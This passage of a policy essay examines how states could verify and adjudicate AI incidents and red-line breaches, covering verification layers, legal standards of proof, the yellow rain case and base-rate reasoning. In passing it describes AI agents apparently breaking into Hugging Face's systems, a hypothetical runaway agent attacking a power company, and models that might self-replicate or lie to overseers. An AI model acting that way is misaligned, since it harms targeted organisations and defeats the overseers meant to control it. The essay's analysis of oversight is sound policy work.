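The United States and China agreed in September to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

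The channel could be useful even without answers to all of this. If a runaway agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know at once whether the United States was attacking it, and a call could prevent retaliation. Like the Standing Consultative Commission, the channel connects the accuser and the accused. Somebody would still have to check the American explanation, and neither government has given the channel inspectors.

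Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of what they agreed. He said the agreement required human involvement in "any military decisions", but also described it as ruling out autonomy for "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the agreement under the first description but probably not under the second. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Without a published text or an agreed judge, each government can apply the description that suits it.

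### What an adjudicator can learn without permission

Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods partly by whether the suspected state has to consent. Without consent, a rival can use satellites to look for the heat of a hidden data centre, estimate its electricity consumption, and follow shipments of chips and large payments. It can also encourage whistleblowers. The American securities regulator, for example, rewards people who report fraud with 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Inspectors need permission to enter a data centre, interview developers or read training records.

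This division largely determines what an adjudicator can prove. Heat and electricity use can show that someone is running a very large number of chips, which is good evidence against a state that has declared none. But to establish whether a model can replicate itself or has lied to its overseers, an adjudicator needs the weights, the logs or a witness who has seen them.

Scher and Thiergart identify a further problem with testing another country's model, which is that its government could hand over a weaker model and keep the dangerous one. The protected hardware they propose for such tests could also check that the tested weights match those in use. Until chips are secure enough for this, they expect that giving inspectors physical access to the data centre can often substitute for the missing technology.

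Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence agencies. The hardware needs years of development, while interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon. All six are meant for operations that run thousands of chips for months, so they could miss a dangerous model small enough for one server. Baker and colleagues also note that an adjudicator could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

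### Three standards of proof

An adjudicator with access still has to decide how convincing the evidence must be. The OPCW's attribution team uses the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is common in international fact-finding. The team needs reliable information from which a prudent observer could conclude that the event happened, but it does not have to rule out every other explanation.

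In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice held that charges of exceptional gravity against a state require evidence that is "fully conclusive". For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". Requiring stronger proof for graver accusations protects states from being accused on thin evidence, but it also helps a state that commits a grave violation and hides it well.

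The Court had partly dealt with hidden evidence in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines or that Albania knew about them. The Court refused to shift the burden of proof to Albania merely because the minefield was in its territory. But because a victim often can't obtain direct proof from a place that another state controls, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse" to inference and circumstantial evidence, provided the inference left no room for reasonable doubt.

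Albania had kept a close watch on the channel. Naval experts appointed by the Court visited the coast and concluded that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court inferred that Albania had known about the minelaying and found it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

The rule fits AI well, because the developer usually holds the logs. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whose model was behind the July intrusion. If OpenAI had never come forward, an adjudicator might have inferred its responsibility from circumstantial evidence, such as payments for the computers that the agents used or a match between the times of the attack and OpenAI's tests.

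*Corfu Channel* also shows the rule's limits. The Court asked Britain for certain naval orders, Britain refused, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. An AI company would make the same argument about trade secrets. A treaty should therefore require developers to keep their logs and show them to inspectors in confidence. If logs are missing without a good explanation, the adjudicator should be allowed to assume that the logs would have supported the accusation.

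### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons from moulds as weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described a yellow substance that fell from the sky and made people ill, and an American laboratory had found the poisons on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. If the accusation was true, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

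Scientists led by Matthew Meselson of Harvard found that samples of the yellow spots were mostly pollen, which was hollow, as it is after bees digest it. They argued that yellow rain was the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms to defecate. They later stood under such a shower in Thailand. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain tested many more samples without confirming the original finding. UN investigators could not reach a conclusion. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and some researchers still think attacks took place.

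The refugees may have been honest. Many had fled real military attacks, and people who fall ill after a strange yellow shower can reasonably connect the two. But officials mishandled the evidence. They went public before a second laboratory had confirmed the result, the samples had passed through many hands, and nobody had first checked whether leaves from places with no reported attack had yellow spots too.

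OPCW practice guards against much of this. Inspectors seal and track each sample and send it to at least two approved laboratories, along with control samples. An adjudicator could treat AI evidence similarly. If a government claims that a rival's model wrote an attack program, two teams should analyse the program separately, without knowing who is accused, and the set they receive should include programs written by other models and by people. Bessent made a similar claim in November, when he said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. No international body is responsible for checking such claims.

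### Why most flagged systems may be innocent

Even a good test can produce mostly false accusations if violations are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of AI systems break a rule, and that a test catches 90 percent of violations but wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant systems. Out of 1,000 systems, 20 are in violation and the test catches 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 compliant ones. The chance that a flagged system is in violation is

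18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27 percent

An adjudicator who punished every flagged developer would be wrong almost three times out of four. But a flag raises the probability that the developer crossed the red line from 2 to 27 percent, which is a good reason to look more closely.

If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the system, the probability rises to 87 percent. A third flag raises it to 99 percent. This is the main advantage of independent layers of verification like those of Baker and colleagues. Running the same test three times does not have this effect if the same innocent feature, such as an unusual but lawful research setup, triggers a false flag each time.

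The starting figure also matters. A government that suspects 20 percent of its rival's systems would put the probability of a violation after one flag at 82 percent. Two governments could therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether a violation is likely. To avoid this, they would need to agree on the starting figure as well as the test, or require enough independent evidence that the starting figure hardly matters.

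### The novice biology trial

Real evidence on dangerous capabilities is often weaker than that invented test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups tried laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus.

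Very few people in either group completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

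If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85 percent chance that AI helped at all and a 13 percent chance that it at least doubled success. Courts do not define their standards as percentages, but assigning some makes the comparison easier:

| Standard, with an illustrative probability | Red line at any uplift | Red line at doubled success |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (10%) | Met | Barely met |
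| Reasonable grounds to believe (40%) | Met | Not met |
| More likely than not (over 50%) | Met | Not met |
| Fully conclusive (99%) | Not met | Not met |

Both a company saying that the trial found no significant effect and a campaigner saying that AI probably helped could be telling the truth. "Not significant" means that the trial did not rule out chance; it does not mean that AI is harmless. The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the main measure because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how the trial had gone.

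A bigger trial would narrow the interval, whose width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants. If the estimate stayed at 1.4, about 540 people would be enough to exclude both no effect and a doubling at the usual 95 percent level. That is three and a half times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and developers would probably have replaced the tested models before the results came out.

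### "Cannot rule out"

When the evidence is this uncertain, the verdict often depends on who has the burden of proof. Neither an accuser nor the developer could prove conclusively whether the models in the biology trial doubled novices' success, so whichever side had to do so would lose.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show how much the standard of proof can matter. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, Reuters reported. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

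Suppose a treaty forbade further work on a model at the Critical level without an inspectorate's approval. If the inspectorate had to prove that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI's August statement would not have been enough, because a company can be unable to rule out something it considers unlikely. Work could have continued for another 25 days. If OpenAI had to prove that Astra was below that level, its statement would have meant that further work needed approval from 7 August.

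OpenAI did not wait for certainty before pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Anthropic similarly applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. To their credit, both companies accepted some of the burden of proof, but they could also decide when they had met it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level but does not forbid its release, so OpenAI began releasing Astra, with restrictions on its cyber skills, two days after declaring it Critical.

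The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for evidence that a line was crossed. If accusers carry it, a developer gains by running few tests and keeping poor records. Placing it on developers gives them a reason to overstate their confidence, because admitting that they "cannot rule out" a crossing would count against them. The developer should carry the burden for capability lines because it has the evidence, but it should have to provide results from specified tests, not just a confident statement. The required certainty must also be realistic, since proving a very low failure rate can take millions of trials without a failure.

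For past acts, the burden of proof should start with the accuser, because a company can't easily prove that none of its thousands of AI instances ever entered a particular server. But once the accuser has shown reasonable grounds, the company should have to produce its logs.

### Inspection, suspension and sanction

The right standard depends on what follows from the finding, for the same reason that a costly false alarm justifies a higher trigger.

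An inspection should need only reasonable suspicion, because the developer loses some time and perhaps some secrets, while the inspection produces evidence that no one else has. The 27 percent chance after one flag would easily meet that standard. The voting rule matters as much as the standard. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, at least 30 of 51 council members would have to vote in favour. The chemical rule suits AI better, because someone can delete logs within minutes. However, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so a permissive rule may go unused. Rivals might also request inspections to steal trade secrets, and the treaty should let the council penalise a state that does so repeatedly.

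A temporary suspension should require reasonable grounds to believe that a system has crossed the line. Waiting for conclusive proof would defeat its purpose if the harm is irreversible. The International Court of Justice can similarly order a state to stop an activity while a case continues, without first deciding that anyone broke the law, if the claimed rights are plausible and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. But suspending a model that hospitals and companies use can do serious damage, so a suspension should expire after perhaps 30 days unless a panel renews it. Suspicion alone should be enough to briefly delay the publication of a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

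A country that buys AI may want to act without an international finding. At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that when a government buys an AI system, the terms should let it switch the system off, Berliner Zeitung reported. That would protect Barbados from its supplier, but not from an AI agent that attacks one of its banks from abroad.

Sanctions need more proof, and how much depends on the target. A fine on a company could rest on clear evidence well above the balance of probabilities, because a court can order the money repaid if new evidence appears. A finding that a state deliberately broke the treaty can lead to trade restrictions or worse, so it should require conclusive proof. That standard would benefit secretive states, so refusing an inspection should be a separate violation. An adjudicator can prove a refusal conclusively without knowing what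 the inspection would have found. No single body should both run the monitoring and impose the punishment. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement when a verification tool can also shut systems down.

The July attack could have gone through all three stages. Suppose that when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, five developers had models capable of it and were equally likely to be responsible. Each would have had a 20 percent chance of being the source, enough to inspect all five and secure their logs. OpenAI's discovery on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible would have justified suspending the models and the test. The reports of late August, with transcripts from both sides of the break-in, could have supported a fine. A finding against the United States would have needed different evidence, about what its officials knew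 and had failed to require. Most of that evidence is in government files that neither company can open.
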